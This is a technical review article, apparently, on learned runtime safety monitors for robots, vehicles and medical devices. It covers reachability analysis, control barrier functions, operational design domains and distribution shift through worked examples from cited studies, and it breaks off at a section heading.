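# Learned safety monitors for autonomous systems: their assumptions about context, disturbances and past behaviour, and what happens when the environment shifts

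## What a learned safety monitor is and what it takes for granted

A safety monitor watches a system such as a robot, vehicle or medical device while it runs and signals when the system is unsafe or soon will be. Many monitors are simple rules that engineers write by hand. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a factory robot that must not hit anyone. Its monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser detects. A learned safety monitor uses a rule that comes at least partly from data, such as recorded drives, simulated crashes or images that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

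A learned monitor can work on systems for which nobody can write down a safety rule. But it depends on the conditions that produced its training data, and many of its failures result from that dependence.

### A drone that must not hit the floor

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) tested their safety method on a small drone learning by trial and error to fly up and down close to the ground. The task controller flies the drone. Here it is a learning algorithm that flies badly early on; in other systems it might be a route planner or a person at a joystick. The safety monitor checks the task controller's proposed actions. The fallback is the action or controller that takes over after an alarm, which for a falling drone means full upward thrust.

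The drone fails in any state where it touches the floor, but a monitor that waited for such a state would act too late. Suppose full thrust slows the drone's fall by a = 4 metres per second every second. A drone falling at v = 4 metres per second then needs v²/(2a) = 16/8 = 2 metres to stop. If it has that speed at a height of 1.5 metres, it has not failed yet, but it can no longer avoid hitting the floor. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) therefore distinguish between avoiding failure now and being in the safe set, the states from which some course of action keeps the system out of failure indefinitely. The falling drone's safe set contains every combination of height h and downward speed v for which h is at least v²/(2a).

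Few systems have so tidy a formula. A general method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, assigns a number V(x) to every state x:

V(x) = min { g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

Here g(x) is the present margin to failure (the drone's height), u is an action, and f gives the next state. The disturbance, d, is the part of the motion that the model does not explain, such as wind or model error. The computation assumes the best available action against the worst disturbance at each step, and keeps the smallest margin along the way. For the drone falling in still air, V is h − v²/(2a), the lowest height the drone will reach if it brakes as hard as it can from now on. The safe set is the set of states where V is zero or more.

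Fisac and colleagues' monitor lets the task controller's action through unchanged while V is positive, and replaces it with the safest available action once V reaches zero. This makes it a safety filter, which is a monitor that can also replace a proposed action with a safer one.

Other monitors only warn. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) describes one for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a runway. The monitor forecasts how far the aircraft will stray from the centreline and raises an alarm when the pessimistic end of the forecast crosses a limit, such as 5 metres. The rest of the system then handles the response, perhaps by making an emergency stop or switching to a less efficient component that engineers trust more. The warning is useful only if it leaves time to act. A filter acts immediately,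 but it needs a fallback that works. In Hsu and colleagues' scheme, a filter approves an action only if the fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards, so a filter with a weak fallback has to intervene early and often.

Both kinds of monitor can miss a danger by letting an unsafe case pass, or raise a false alarm by flagging a safe one. Avoiding only one of these errors is trivial, since a monitor can flag every case or none. A drone can avoid falling by never taking off, but Hsu and colleagues remark that customers may well return a robot that avoids collisions by never moving. They also recall early self-driving prototypes that failed to find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. For medicine, Weimer's university lecture *Dataset Shifts in Autonomous Systems* (2019) gives the example of the pulse oximeter, a sensor that reads heart rate. Its reading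 is often wrong when the patient moves, which can cause a false alarm.

A mistake in the system does not always create danger. Sharifi and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance from it. A monitor that flagged every wrong label would raise a false alarm here.

### Why the rule comes from data

One reason is that the computation needed to solve the equation for V on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. Beyond that, researchers train neural networks to approximate V.

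Often there is no trustworthy model to solve. For example, nobody has good equations for how the contents of an open bag shift when a robot arm tugs at it. Measurement does not always help. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain.

A self-driving car has to find pedestrians in camera images, and Ferreira and colleagues regard neural networks as the only workable way to do this in uncontrolled surroundings. The network's own confidence score cannot serve as the monitor, because the network can give a wrong answer a high score.

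Some hazards are easy to recognise but hard to define. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. A spill is obvious in a photograph, yet very hard to express as a condition on positions and speeds. As with the drone, failure can become unavoidable before it happens. Once the arm has yanked the bottom of the bag up too fast, the sweets will come out even if the arm then slows down. They train a classifier on examples of safe and failed situations, and use a learned model of the world to identify which situations lead to failure.

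Such a world model consists of an encoder, which compresses camera images and other readings into a much shorter list of numbers called the latent, and a predictor of how the latent changes when the robot acts. A latent safety filter works on this latent. *AnySafe* (2025) describes the filter's two parts as a value function, which measures how close the robot is to inevitable failure, and a policy that steers the robot away from it. Both parts learn from futures that the world model predicts, and these predictions can be too optimistic where the model lacks data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) aims to correct this weakness.

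### What a guarantee promises

Every safety guarantee in this field is conditional. If its assumptions hold, the system stays safe, or stays safe with a stated probability. Hsu and colleagues give the two standard forms. Under a robust guarantee, the system never enters a failure state if every disturbance stays within a set D. Under a probabilistic guarantee, if disturbances follow a known distribution, the probability that the system never fails is at least 1 − δ, for some small δ that the designer picks.

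A crash under a robust guarantee proves that some assumption was false, whereas a crash under a probabilistic guarantee can happen even when every assumption holds. Hsu and colleagues find the probabilistic form reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where the stakes are limited. They find it more troubling for cars, because the most serious events on the road tend to be rare and a statistical assessment can miss them.

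A safety guarantee specifies the conditions under which a particular kind of failure will not happen. Makers of automated cars similarly declare an operational design domain, which is the roads, weather and hours for which they designed the vehicle. People sometimes object that offering a guarantee means promising absolute safety, which is impossible, but Hsu and colleagues call this a misreading. Their reply is fair, though someone still has to check that the conditions hold when the system is in use.

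Guarantees for learned monitors require stronger conditions. Hsu and colleagues stress that a neural network that approximates V carries no guarantee by itself. Statistical theory can supply a probabilistic one if training and operation draw their cases from the same distribution. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) prove a bound on missed dangers under a similar condition, that the dangers met in use are statistically interchangeable with those used to set the alarm threshold. Nakamura and colleagues accept that even a perfectly computed latent safety filter would give assurance only with respect to its training data. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) states that its reliance on learned representations and dynamics rules out formal guarantees.

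### Four assumptions

Four assumptions recur in the design of learned monitors. Not every monitor needs all of them.

| Assumption | What the designer takes for granted | An everyday way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed context | Grip, payload, patient and the like match what the monitor expects | Rain makes the road slippery and braking distances grow |
| Separable data | Some function of the monitor's inputs divides safe cases from unsafe ones with a margin | Black ice and wet asphalt look the same to the camera |
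| Bounded disturbances | Whatever the model leaves out stays within a stated range | A gust between two buildings is stronger than the designer allowed for |
| Repeatable past behaviour | A state that was safe before will be safe again | Brakes wear, and last year's stopping point is now too late |

Context means conditions that change what is safe but are not part of the measured state. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, define it as whatever stays fixed over the future period the safety computation covers but varies between deployments, such as the layout of a race track or the grip of its surface. They warn that a safety calculation based on too high a value for grip will overestimate the set of states from which the car can recover. With the figures used earlier for the drone, a payload of only about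 a sixth of its weight halves its braking power, so stopping from 4 metres per second takes 4 metres instead of 2. At that speed and a height of 3 metres, the empty drone can stop before it hits the ground, but the loaded one cannot.

The assumption that the data are separable comes from how a monitor is trained. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) learn a control barrier function. Such a function is non-negative on a safe set, and some available action can always keep its rate of change high enough for the system to stay in that set. They require the function to exceed a positive margin at every safe sample and to lie below a negative margin at every unsafe one. If a safe and an unsafe sample are close together, the function has to drop steeply between them, and if they coincide, no function can meet both requirements.

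A drone hovering at one metre and a drone plunging through one metre can produce the same still image. Mootz and colleagues point out that if a latent safety filter's encoder gives a safe and an unsafe state the same latent, the filter must treat them alike, so it either misses the danger or refuses the safe action. A better encoder can recover information that the old one discarded, but only if the sensors recorded it. The hidden payload causes the same problem, because when a learner receives only height and speed, an unmeasured context makes the data seem contradictory.

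The designer has to choose a numerical bound on disturbances. If gusts can add up to 1 metre per second squared to the empty drone's downward acceleration, its stopping distance from 4 metres per second grows from 2 metres to about 2.7. A more cautious bound of 3 metres per second squared gives 8 metres, which rules out that speed in almost any room. Fisac and colleagues explain that a tight bound leaves the task controller more freedom, but a bound that fails to cover the real disturbance can void the guarantee. They illustrate this risk by switching on a fan beneath the drone. A designer could also treat the payload as a disturbance instead of as context, but the empty drone would then always have to fly as cautiously as a full one.

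The assumption about past behaviour is the most intuitive of the four. Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*, design a controller for jobs that repeat, such as laps of a race track. It stores every state from every successful run and treats those states as safe because the system has already reached its goal from each of them. The controller needs one successful run to start from, which for a race car can be a very slow lap. The reasoning is sound as long as every run has the same starting point, constraints and objective, and the real system moves exactly as the model predicts. But as its tyres wear, a car may lose grip in a corner at a speed that was safe on earlier laps.

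### Distribution shift and its kinds

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced the data and the conditions in operation. Weimer defines it using inputs x, labels y and their joint distribution p(x, y). For a monitor, x might be a camera image and a speed reading, and y the verdict "safe" or "dangerous". Since p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x), a change in either factor can shift the joint distribution.

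In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule for what counts as dangerous stays the same. For example, fog or snow alters what a car's camera records. Ferreira and colleagues give another example, in which a pedestrian detector trained on summer images has to detect people in winter coats, whom the car must still avoid.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and danger. A flat tyre, which Weimer lists among the common causes of distribution shift, is an example. The road, the speed and the gap to the car ahead all look as they did yesterday, but a gap that was long enough then is too short now. A shift detector that examines only the inputs would miss this change.

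Hazards that were not in the training data can also appear. Ferreira and colleagues describe a network trained to label street scenes using a fixed list of categories that did not include dogs. When a dog crosses the road, none of the network's labels is correct. An overturned truck is a borderline case because it belongs to a familiar category but appears in an unfamiliar situation.

Weimer names one more kind, prior probability shift, in which dangerous situations look the same as before but become more or less common, as when a delivery van moves from a quiet suburb to a route past several schools. Real changes rarely involve only one kind of shift. Snow, for example, both whitens the camera image and reduces grip.

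Whether the environment has shifted is a separate question from whether the system is in danger. Ferreira and colleagues argue that many unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are not, and they would rather judge a monitor by whether it catches wrong predictions than by whether it detects unusual data. The assumptions in the table can also fail without any shift. If two states produce the same camera image, they did so during training too. A gust stronger than any in a month of flight logs may still come from the same climate, because a month can be too short to include a gust that strong.

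## Stating and recognising the operating context

A monitor is valid only in certain contexts, so its designers have to state which ones, and the system must be able to detect when it has left them.

### Declaring the domain

Engineers state these conditions in the operational design domain. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) reproduces the car industry's standard definition, which includes place, weather, time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. A delivery robot's domain might be the pavements of one town, in daylight, above freezing. Its makers vouch for it only when its context, meaning the conditions it meets on a particular day, falls within that domain.

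*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every driving situation, so testers try to cover the essential ones. Tests provide evidence only about the parts of the domain that they reach. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) adds that the domain of a system with learned parts may be hard to specify in advance. Engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot specify the domain and have only examples of it.

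That last observation comes from *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of aircraft that land using cameras. It also finds that some engineers define the boundary by the vehicle and its surroundings, while others define it by the range and distribution of the data that reach the neural network. The two boundaries do not always match. For example, a clear evening may satisfy every declared condition even though the low sun produces images unlike any in the training set.

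Even a complete list of allowed conditions would leave out how often each one occurs, and a learned monitor depends on that too. Torfah (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, defines the task so that the frequencies are part of it. Given sensor readings o, the monitor should raise an alarm when

Σ d(s) · μ(o | s) · r(s) > λ

The sum runs over every situation s the system could be in. Here d(s) is how often s occurs, μ(o | s) is the chance that s produces the readings o, r(s) is the risk of s, and λ is the alarm threshold.

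Suppose wet asphalt and black ice give the camera the same dark, glossy image, and this image makes up 10% of driving time in both October and January. Wet asphalt accounts for 9.8% of driving time and ice for 0.2% in October, compared with 7% and 3% in January. At the car's present speed and gap, the risk of a crash is 0 on wet asphalt and 1 on ice. The sum is then 0.002 in October and 0.03 in January, so a monitor with λ = 0.01 should raise an alarm in January but not in October. A list that allows both wet and icy roads doesn't change between the two months, but a monitor that learned its frequencies in October will miss the danger in January.

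A designer could ignore frequencies and have the monitor raise an alarm whenever a dangerous situation might have produced the readings. *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring* (Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues, 2025) rejects this option because such a monitor would usually raise an alarm for most readings.

### The same speed and gap on dry road and on ice

A car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), 40 metres behind a stationary lorry. On dry asphalt it can slow by about 7.5 metres per second every second, so it needs v²/(2a) = 225/15 = 15 metres to stop, ignoring reaction time. On ice it might slow by only 1 metre per second every second, so it would need 112.5 metres to stop and would hit the lorry at about 12 metres per second.

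As with the drone's hidden payload, a monitor that receives only speed and gap cannot distinguish a dry road from an icy one. Suppose 95 of every 100 training examples with these values come from dry roads. A learner that picks the more common label will label the state safe and miss every icy case. If the designer assumed ice at all times, the car could travel at no more than 8.9 metres per second with a 40-metre gap, although 24.5 would be safe on dry asphalt.

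Making the surface a third input removes the contradiction, because the margin becomes the gap minus v²/(2a), with a different deceleration a for each surface. But the car then has to identify which surface it is on, and a record of safe stops on dry asphalt is no evidence about whether it can stop safely on ice.

### Fitting the monitor to one patient

For a medical device, the context can be the person wearing it. An artificial pancreas treats type 1 diabetes with a glucose sensor, a controller that chooses the insulin dose, and a pump that delivers it. Too much insulin lowers blood glucose and can cause seizures, loss of consciousness or death, while too little lets glucose rise, which damages tissue and in extreme cases also kills. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitor that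 checks each of the controller's commands before the pump carries it out.

The patient's possible states are divided into three regions of operation: safe, hazardous, and possibly hazardous. In a possibly hazardous state, at least one action can still return the patient to safety, but without such an action the patient will enter the hazardous region. A command is an unsafe control action if it puts the patient in a possibly hazardous state that becomes hazardous while the command still has an effect.

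Experts write the form of the monitor's rules, and data supply the missing numbers. The twelve rules use blood glucose, the estimated amount of insulin still active in the body, and the direction in which each is moving. One rule forbids the controller to reduce insulin when glucose is above target and rising while active insulin is falling and already below a threshold β. (Zhou and colleagues call such a combination of readings a "context", but these readings are measured. What differs from user to user without being measured is how the body responds to insulin.)

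To find β for each patient, the team deliberately caused faults in the controller's software, for example by freezing a value or forcing it to its maximum. They ran 882 such simulations for each of 20 virtual patients, each covering about 12 hours. An optimiser then placed the thresholds using the runs that ended in a hazard. If r is how far a hazardous sample lies inside the region that the rule forbids, the optimiser minimises the average of

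e^(−r) + r − 1/(1 + e^(−2r))

This penalty grows exponentially when a hazardous sample falls outside the forbidden region, and roughly in proportion to r when the region extends much further than necessary. It is lowest at a small positive r, so the threshold is close to the hazardous data but on the cautious side.

In one of the two simulators, the same set of faults led to hazards in 6.7% of runs for one patient and 92.4% for another. Zhou and colleagues also compared personal thresholds with shared ones, which they learned from a random 70% of the patients and applied to the rest. For the three patients whose results they report, the shared thresholds missed 21% to 28% of hazards, while the personal ones missed at most 2%. False alarms stayed below 1% with both.

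The monitor with personal thresholds raised its alarm about two hours before the hazard on average. The researchers then let several monitors intervene, all with the same response to an alarm:

| Monitor | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused by false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rules with personal thresholds | 54.0% | 8 |
| Decision tree | 40.3% | 227 |
| Neural network | 39.0% | 177 |
| Forecast from a standard glucose model | 4.3% | 123 |

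The personal monitor detected nearly every hazard but prevented only about half. Zhou and colleagues attribute some of the gap to the equipment, because the system can act only through an insulin pump, which can stop delivering insulin but cannot remove what it has already given. The response was also crude, since it either stopped insulin or gave a fixed maximum.

Another test changed the conditions by using runs without any injected faults. The F1 score, which falls with both missed dangers and false alarms, dropped by at least 48.9% for the purely learned monitors and by 3.9% for the expert rules. Having experts choose the form of the rules seems to have kept those rules from fitting the peculiarities of the faulty runs.

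The thresholds stay fixed once the optimiser has set them. Zhou and colleagues suggest fitting them offline to several days of data from a real patient, which assumes that the patient's response to insulin changes slowly. They also assume that the sensors have no faults. Their virtual patients neither eat nor exercise during a simulation, as if they had gone to bed after dinner, so the stated context leaves out midday meals and afternoon exercise. The rules would still react to glucose readings in those situations, but the experiments do not test whether thresholds learned under overnight conditions would suit the daytime.

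### Working out the context by experiment or from measurements

Some systems meet several contexts in a day, so a monitor fitted to only one is not enough. *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (Baumann and Schön, 2024) studies a robot that must identify its context before it tries anything risky. The robot was a Furuta pendulum, a motor-driven arm that must keep a pole balanced upright. Before each trial, the researchers used a random number generator to decide whether to attach one of two weights to the pole or none. The added weight changes how the pole moves, but the pendulum has no sensor that measures the weight. SafeOpt, a learning algorithm that tries only settings it calculates to be safe with high probability, then tuned the balancing controller.

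The method begins with a photograph of the weight, from which a classifier estimates the probability of each known context and a bound on its error for that image. If the estimate minus the error bound exceeds a chosen level, p_safe, the robot accepts the context and proceeds with learning. Otherwise, it runs a controller known to be safe, adds a test signal that makes the pendulum move, and compares the recorded motion with recordings from earlier contexts. The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. If the motion matches a stored recording, the robot identifies the context and labels the photograph with it, which adds a training example for the classifier.

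Baumann and Schön prove that each learning trial is safe with probability at least

(1 − δ_safe) · p_safe · (1 − δ_class) · (1 − δ_MMD)

The three δ terms are the permitted error probabilities of SafeOpt, the classifier's bound and the identification experiment. With p_safe = 0.8, the value used in the simulations, and each δ set to 1%, the guarantee is about 78% per trial. That would be far too low for a car, but the observed results were much better. In the trials on the real pendulum, the pole never fell, and the experiments identified the weight correctly every time. In a simulated comparison of 1,000 trials, SafeOpt failed 55 times when it ignored the context and never failed when it first identified or classified the context.

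The main drawback is the added time. An identification experiment lasts 12.5 seconds, as long as a learning trial, so running one before every trial doubles the total time. The classifier saves some of that time, but it learns slowly. After 312 photographs it could recognise one of the weights with a confidence above 70%. In a separate test on ten kinds of German traffic sign, the bounds were still too wide after 1,000 images to support almost any decision. After 10,000 images, they supported confident decisions for only some of the signs.

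The bounds also rest on assumptions that are hard to check. One caps how irregular the true relation between image and context can be. Baumann and Schön chose a value they considered cautious, and they acknowledge that estimating it from data is still a research problem. The identification guarantee also needs enough data to tell the contexts apart. By their calculation, guaranteeing that the system could distinguish no weight from the lighter of the two weights would have taken about 350,000 data points. They collected 2,500, so the theorem does not cover the correct identifications they observed experimentally in that case.

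The classifier's usefulness depends on measurement quality. In a simulation with five weights of different heights, the two tallest differed by only slightly more than the typical measurement error. The classifier was rarely confident about them and made relatively many mistakes on one of the two. Raising p_safe reduced the mistakes, but the robot then had to fall back on experiments more often.

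If the recorded motion matches no stored context, the algorithm treats the context as new and adds it to the list. But the robot runs the identification experiment with a starting controller, which must be safe in every context, including the new one. Baumann and Schön concede that for a mobile robot on different surfaces, such a controller might barely move the robot. A car already at speed on a motorway may have no safe experiment to run. The classifier can also miss a new context when it relies on a photograph. If someone swaps a hollow weight for a solid one that looks the same, the classifier may assign the old label with confidence, and the robot will then skip the experiment that would have revealed the change.

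The method also requires the context to stay constant during a trial, and it treats contexts as separate, differing by some minimum amount. These assumptions suit weights that someone attaches or removes better than a road that gradually freezes during a drive.

### Predicting an exit from the domain

A monitor may not need to identify the context if it can predict that the system is about to leave the conditions it can handle. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) defines the operational design domain as the conditions in which using the learned component does not endanger the system. Its monitor learns to predict from a sequence of observations whether the system will leave that domain. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes how such a monitor can be a decision tree trained in a simulator. Developers run the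 system in many simulated conditions, fit the tree to the results, and search for cases where its predictions are wrong. They then run further simulations based on those cases.

The simulator provides information that is unavailable to the vehicle. In one of Nesterini and colleagues' tests, a self-driving car follows a black car, and a run is safe if the true distance between them always stays between 5 and 15 metres. The monitor cannot measure that distance, so it has to predict a violation 100 simulation steps ahead using only the car's observations, such as features of the camera image.

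Only about 15% of the training runs were unsafe. An earlier method, in which several decision trees vote, labelled all 400 test runs safe, so it was right 83% of the time but caught none of the 69 violations. Nesterini and colleagues instead apply separate penalties to the proportion of unsafe runs missed and the proportion of safe runs flagged, with an extra penalty if either exceeds 70%. Their monitors caught an average of 53 of the 69 violations, and about 95% of their alarms were correct.

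These monitors are short formulas that people can read, so their assumptions are easier to see. One formula requires that, from some point after step 321, the camera image contains fewer than 38 black pixels. In this simulation, many black pixels mean that the car is too close to something black. The same count would mean something else behind a white car or at night, and the formula cannot distinguish these situations.

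A monitor that can identify the operating conditions can also choose a response to suit them. Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, gave a simulated car 15 steering controllers, each trained in a different context. Their monitor takes as input the weather, the time of day, whether the car is at an intersection, and the distance to other road users. It then picks the controller least likely to break the safety rule, or switches to a slow fail-safe controller if it predicts that none of them is safe enough. During training, the algorithm tests the combination of controller and context for which its predictions are most uncertain. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues prove that, if the probability of a violation follows a logistic model, the gap between the learned monitor and the best possible one of its type shrinks as the number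 of tests grows.

In one check with four controllers, the monitor could not reliably tell heavy rain at noon from heavy rain at sunset. This did little harm, because the controllers trained for these two contexts performed almost equally well in both. Confusing two contexts is dangerous only when they require different actions, as dry asphalt and ice do.

A lack of suitable controllers caused more trouble. In the contexts for which the 15 controllers had been trained, up to 80% of lane-keeping runs and up to 70% of runs in busier city traffic were safe, if Luque-Cerpa and colleagues accepted a 30% rate of unnecessary switches to the fail-safe. They then tested the same controllers across all 140 combinations of conditions in the lane-keeping task and all 700 in the city. Every method they compared broke the safety rule in more than half of the runs. Using the fail-safe more readily improved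 the results by up to 30% in lane keeping and 20% in the city. The monitor had been trained on the full range of conditions, but the car had no good controller for many of them.

Deciding what to do after leaving the domain is a separate problem. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a monitor that detects weakening brakes. The monitor alone cannot decide whether the car should brake earlier, avoid hazardous conditions or stop altogether. Colwell and colleagues propose shrinking the domain while the vehicle is running. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) explains that, in this approach, health monitors report the vehicle's state to a component that works out the current restrictions. Another component checks that the vehicle stays within them, and a supervisor can order an emergency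 manoeuvre if it does not. If the brakes are weak, the reduced domain might still include slow roads.

When a monitor learns in simulation, the simulator determines which contexts it trains on. If the simulator cannot produce black ice, the search for counterexamples will never find a crash on black ice. On a real icy road, the monitor might raise an alarm because the image looks unusual, or fail to raise one because the ice looks like an ordinary wet road.

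## Learning the boundary between safe and unsafe states

Even when the context stays the same, a monitor learns from a limited number of examples and must then classify every state in between. Most methods fit a function h(x) that is positive for safe states, negative for unsafe ones, and zero on the boundary.

### Separating two sets of points

Srinivasan, Dabholkar and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions Using a Supervised Machine Learning Approach*, fitted a control barrier function for a simulated robot that had no map of the obstacles around it. The robot measures distances with LiDAR, a laser scanner. Each point where a laser beam hits an obstacle becomes an unsafe sample. The algorithm then adds a safe sample a fixed distance d back along the beam, towards the robot, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

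A support vector machine separates the two sets. This is a classifier that places the boundary so as to leave the widest possible gap on both sides. A straight line rarely separates obstacles from open floor, so the method compares points using a Gaussian kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ²)

The kernel equals 1 when two points coincide and fades towards 0 as they move apart, and σ determines how fast it fades. A weighted sum of such bumps can have a zero line that curves around an obstacle of almost any shape. To choose the weights w, training minimises

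½‖w‖² + C⁺ · (total shortfall of safe samples) + C⁻ · (total shortfall of unsafe samples)

A sample has a shortfall if it lies on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and smaller weights give a wider gap between the two classes. Srinivasan and colleagues make C⁻, the penalty for shortfalls in unsafe samples, infinite so that no unsafe sample can end up on the safe side. They keep C⁺, the penalty for shortfalls in safe samples, finite. Where safe and unsafe samples lie close together, the boundary therefore classifies some safe samples as unsafe, and the robot stays a little further from the obstacle.

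They prove that h is negative at every unsafe sample. The proof covers only the samples, so they also have to assume that the beams are close enough together to capture the shape of the surroundings. Some scanners have 0.08 degrees between beams, which leaves about 1.4 centimetres between hits at 10 metres.

### Why correct labels are not enough

Robey and colleagues object that this training does not ensure that the system always has an action that will keep it on the safe side. A classifier that labels every height above the floor as safe locates the floor correctly, but it would also label the drone from earlier as safe, even though that drone is falling too fast to stop in time.

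A control barrier function has to meet a condition on motion as well. Suppose the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action. Then h is a control barrier function if, at every state in the region of interest, some available action satisfies

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side of the inequality is the rate at which h changes under that action. On the right side, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, the simplest choice being α(h) = h. So h may fall quickly while it is large, must fall more slowly as it nears zero, and must not fall at all once it reaches zero. At each moment, a safety filter picks, from the actions that satisfy the inequality, the one closest to the task controller's proposal. For systems of this form, a computer can solve this small optimisation problem while the robot moves.

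The drone's height alone fails the test. With α(h) = h, a drone at 1.5 metres may descend at no more than 1.5 metres per second, but this one is falling at 4 metres per second, and thrust changes its speed only gradually. Height minus braking distance, z − v²/(2a), passes because under full thrust both quantities shrink at rate v, so their difference stays constant.

The objection probably matters little for Srinivasan and colleagues' robot, which can drive in any direction and so can move straight away from a wall, but it matters much more for systems with significant momentum.

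### Learning from an expert's trajectories

Robey and colleagues build the motion condition into training. They assume that the equations of motion are known and that an expert, such as a human driver, has recorded safe trajectories. Each recording lists the states the system passed through and the expert's action in each.

These recordings contain no unsafe examples, so the method generates artificial ones. It draws a ball of radius ε around every recorded state and joins the balls into a region D, which must lie entirely within the states known to be safe, such as those with enough distance between two vehicles. It then fills a layer around D with samples labelled unsafe. A computer can place these samples on a grid or at random, so nobody has to drive there. The label means only that the expert data do not cover these states, and many of them may be safe.

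Among all the functions that satisfy three constraints, the optimiser looks for the one with the smallest norm, a measure of a function's overall size:

- h(xᵢ) ≥ γ_safe at expert states well inside D
- h(xᵢ) ≤ −γ_unsafe at the artificial unsafe samples
- ∇h(xᵢ) · (f(xᵢ) + g(xᵢ)uᵢ) + α(h(xᵢ)) ≥ γ_dyn at every expert state, where uᵢ is the expert's action there

The three γ values are positive margins. The last constraint addresses the objection to the support vector machine, because the expert's action shows that a suitable action exists. This constraint also affects what the expert should demonstrate. Robey and colleagues recommend recordings that show how to move away from danger, since a driver who never leaves the middle of the lane provides no examples of recovering from its edge.

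### Proving safety between the samples

The constraints are enforced only at the samples, and the margins extend them to the states in between. This works if the functions cannot change too abruptly. A Lipschitz constant L is an upper limit on how much a function changes per unit distance. If h is −0.3 at a sample and L is 5, h is at most −0.3 + 5 × 0.03 = −0.15 within a distance of 0.03 from that sample, which is still negative.

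Suppose every point in the unsafe layer lies within ε̄ of an artificial sample, and every point in D lies within ε of an expert state. Let L_h be the Lipschitz constant of h, and L_q that of the left side of the motion constraint. Robey and colleagues then require:

- ε̄ < γ_unsafe / L_h
- ε ≤ γ_safe / L_h
- ε ≤ γ_dyn / L_q

The condition on ε̄ makes h negative throughout the layer. The condition with γ_safe makes h non-negative around the inner expert states, so the learned safe set is not empty. The condition with γ_dyn means that, anywhere in D, the action from a nearby expert state satisfies the control barrier inequality.

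Together they prove that the system stays safe. The layer surrounds D, and h is negative there, so a system that starts in the learned safe set can leave it only by crossing h = 0 inside D. But everywhere in D some action keeps h from falling below zero, and the filter always chooses such an action. The system therefore stays in the learned set, which lies inside D and so inside the region known to be safe.

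Wide margins allow sparser data but make h steeper. If the two classes lie close together, the drop from γ_safe to −γ_unsafe can break the Lipschitz conditions. Robey and colleagues therefore require h to reach γ_safe only at expert states at least (γ_safe + γ_unsafe)/L_h away from every artificial sample. Expert states closer than that still have to satisfy the motion constraint.

### The method on a plane

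Robey and colleagues checked these conditions on a system with two state variables:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + (x₁² + 1)u₁
ẋ₂ = −x₂ + (x₂² + 1)u₂

A dot marks a rate of change. The system is safe as long as neither variable exceeds 1. Their expert circles the origin at radii of about 0.27, 0.30 and 0.33, and further runs approach these circles from outside and from inside. The artificial unsafe samples lie on circles of radius 0.1 and 0.5. Dividing each margin by the matching spacing gives the steepest slope that the proof permits:

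| Where the condition applies | Margin | Spacing | Highest permitted Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner safe samples | 0.1 | 0.01666 | about 6 |
| Artificial unsafe samples | 0.3 | 0.0333 | about 9 |
| Motion constraint | 0.01 | 0.01666 | about 0.6 |

h has to fall by 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 between the classes. At a slope of 9 this takes a distance of 0.044, and at the stricter slope of 6 it takes 0.067. The gap between the outermost safe circle and the artificial samples beyond it is 0.167, so an average slope of 2.4 is enough. The motion constraint has the strictest limit because its margin is so small.

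The learned function met all the conditions at the samples. To check the conditions, Robey and colleagues used the slope at each sample as the local Lipschitz constant, but the proof requires the steepest slope anywhere in the small ball around the sample, which could be somewhat higher.

The learned safe set is a ring between radii of about 0.23 and 0.40. It excludes the origin because the expert never went there, even though the origin is one unit from both limits. Robey and colleagues say the artificial unsafe samples inside such an unvisited pocket can be omitted if every path from the pocket to real danger must pass through the learned safe set. In simulation, even runs that started well outside D moved into the ring, though the theorem does not cover those starts.

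### The cost of more dimensions

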